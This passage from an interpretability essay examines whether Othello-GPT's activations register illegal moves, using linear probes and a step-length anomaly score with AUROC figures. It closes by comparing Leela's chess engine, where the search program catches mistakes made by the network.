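When the network sampled its own games, 11.5% contained an illegal move. This is higher than 7.1%, partly because the running total at each point leaves out games that already contain an illegal move. Both figures include unlikely moves. The network would make far fewer mistakes if it always played its most probable move, as Li and colleagues' error rate of 0.01% shows.

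To test whether a wrong board code caused the illegal moves in those games, researchers could check whether each illegal move would have been legal on the board that a probe read from the network just beforehand. If the network played c5 when f5 was black, but the probe had read f5 as white and c5 would have been legal on that board, an error in the network's code for f5 would explain the move.

Researchers would need a careful control, though. Cao and colleagues' linear probe gets 99.4% of squares right, but a board has 64 squares, so if the errors were independent, about a third of boards would have at least one. Researchers should therefore compare illegal moves with legal moves made at the same stage of other games, and count only errors on squares that affect whether the move is legal. Until someone does this, the best evidence that a wrong code leads Othello-GPT to a wrong move comes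 from edits, in which experimenters cause the errors themselves.

### Signs of an illegal move

A system can make mistakes without registering them. Cao and colleagues show that Othello-GPT's activations contain information about whether a move was legal, which could be a first step towards the model registering its own mistakes.

They took randomly generated legal games and replaced one move with an illegal one, leaving the earlier moves unchanged. Their probe for telling legal from illegal moves, which reads the activation vector for that move, was right 89% of the time. The probe that also names the kind of violation was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among its four possible answers.

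Both probes needed labelled examples, but the team's step-length method, which looks for unusually short steps between successive vectors, needs only a sample of legal games. The table gives each method's AUROC, the probability that a random illegal move scores higher than a random legal one.

| Method | AUROC for illegal moves |
|---|---|
| Trained linear probe | 0.94 |
| Step length in the activations | 0.68 |
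| Step length in the best of eight sparse autoencoders | 0.75 |
| Chance | 0.50 |

With a score of 0.68, the step-length method is a poor detector of illegal moves. At the best threshold Cao and colleagues found, it caught 66% of the illegal moves and correctly passed 68% of the legal ones.

The probes did worst on moves to occupied squares, even though whether a square is empty is the easiest fact to read from the network. The network marks a4 as occupied by copying the a4 token from the game record, so a second a4 token may look much like the first and leave little sign of an error.

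### Does the network use the signal?

The step-length score can't be something the network uses at the moment of the illegal move. If $g_t$ measures how much shorter than usual the step at move $t$ is, the score is

$$S_t = \sqrt{2}\,(A_t - B_t),$$

where $A_t$ is the average of $g$ over the suspect move and the three moves after it, and $B_t$ is the average over the four moves before it. When the suspect move arrives, the network hasn't yet received the three later ones. The observer also needs to know how long each step usually is, which Cao and colleagues calculated from other games. The network could in principle compute something similar a few moves later, because attention can read earlier vectors, but nobody has found a component that does.

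The network could use the signal that the trained probes read, since it is available immediately, but there are reasons to doubt that it does. Its training games contained no illegal moves, so training never rewarded any particular response to one. The signal could easily be a by-product, because the network has already computed which moves are legal before the next token arrives, and attention can carry that information forward. Cao and colleagues suggest pushing the activations towards an illegal move to see what happens.

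Adding almost any large vector to the activations changes the network's predictions, so a change alone wouldn't show that the network was handling an error. A useful change would be better evidence, such as the network ignoring the impossible move and continuing from the position before it.

These tests also concern mistakes in the record, because the experimenters inserted the illegal moves. To detect its *own* mistake, a network would have to detect that its board code was wrong. Later moves sometimes provide evidence of this. Suppose the network wrongly encoded f5 as black in the example position, and White then played c5. That move is legal only if f5 is white, so a system that checked its board code against new moves could correct the square. Such a system would combine an internal model with detection, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect real systems to do.

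Othello-GPT has some of what error correction requires, since it gives each possible move a probability and then receives the move that was played. During training, a program uses the mismatch to adjust the weights. That program stops running when training ends, and no experiment has found anything inside the network that does the same job. Li and colleagues saw a later layer change an edited disc back to its original colour, but that layer might have worked out the colour again from the record of moves, without comparing it with the edited colour.

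Leela's full engine can catch some of its network's mistakes. Besides choosing moves, the network estimates each side's chance of winning. In 97% of the puzzles where the last layers dropped the solution, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose. The network doesn't make this comparison when it picks a move, because it would have to run again on each of the two later positions. The search program runs the network on those positions and compares the results, and with enough search the engine finds the dropped solutions.
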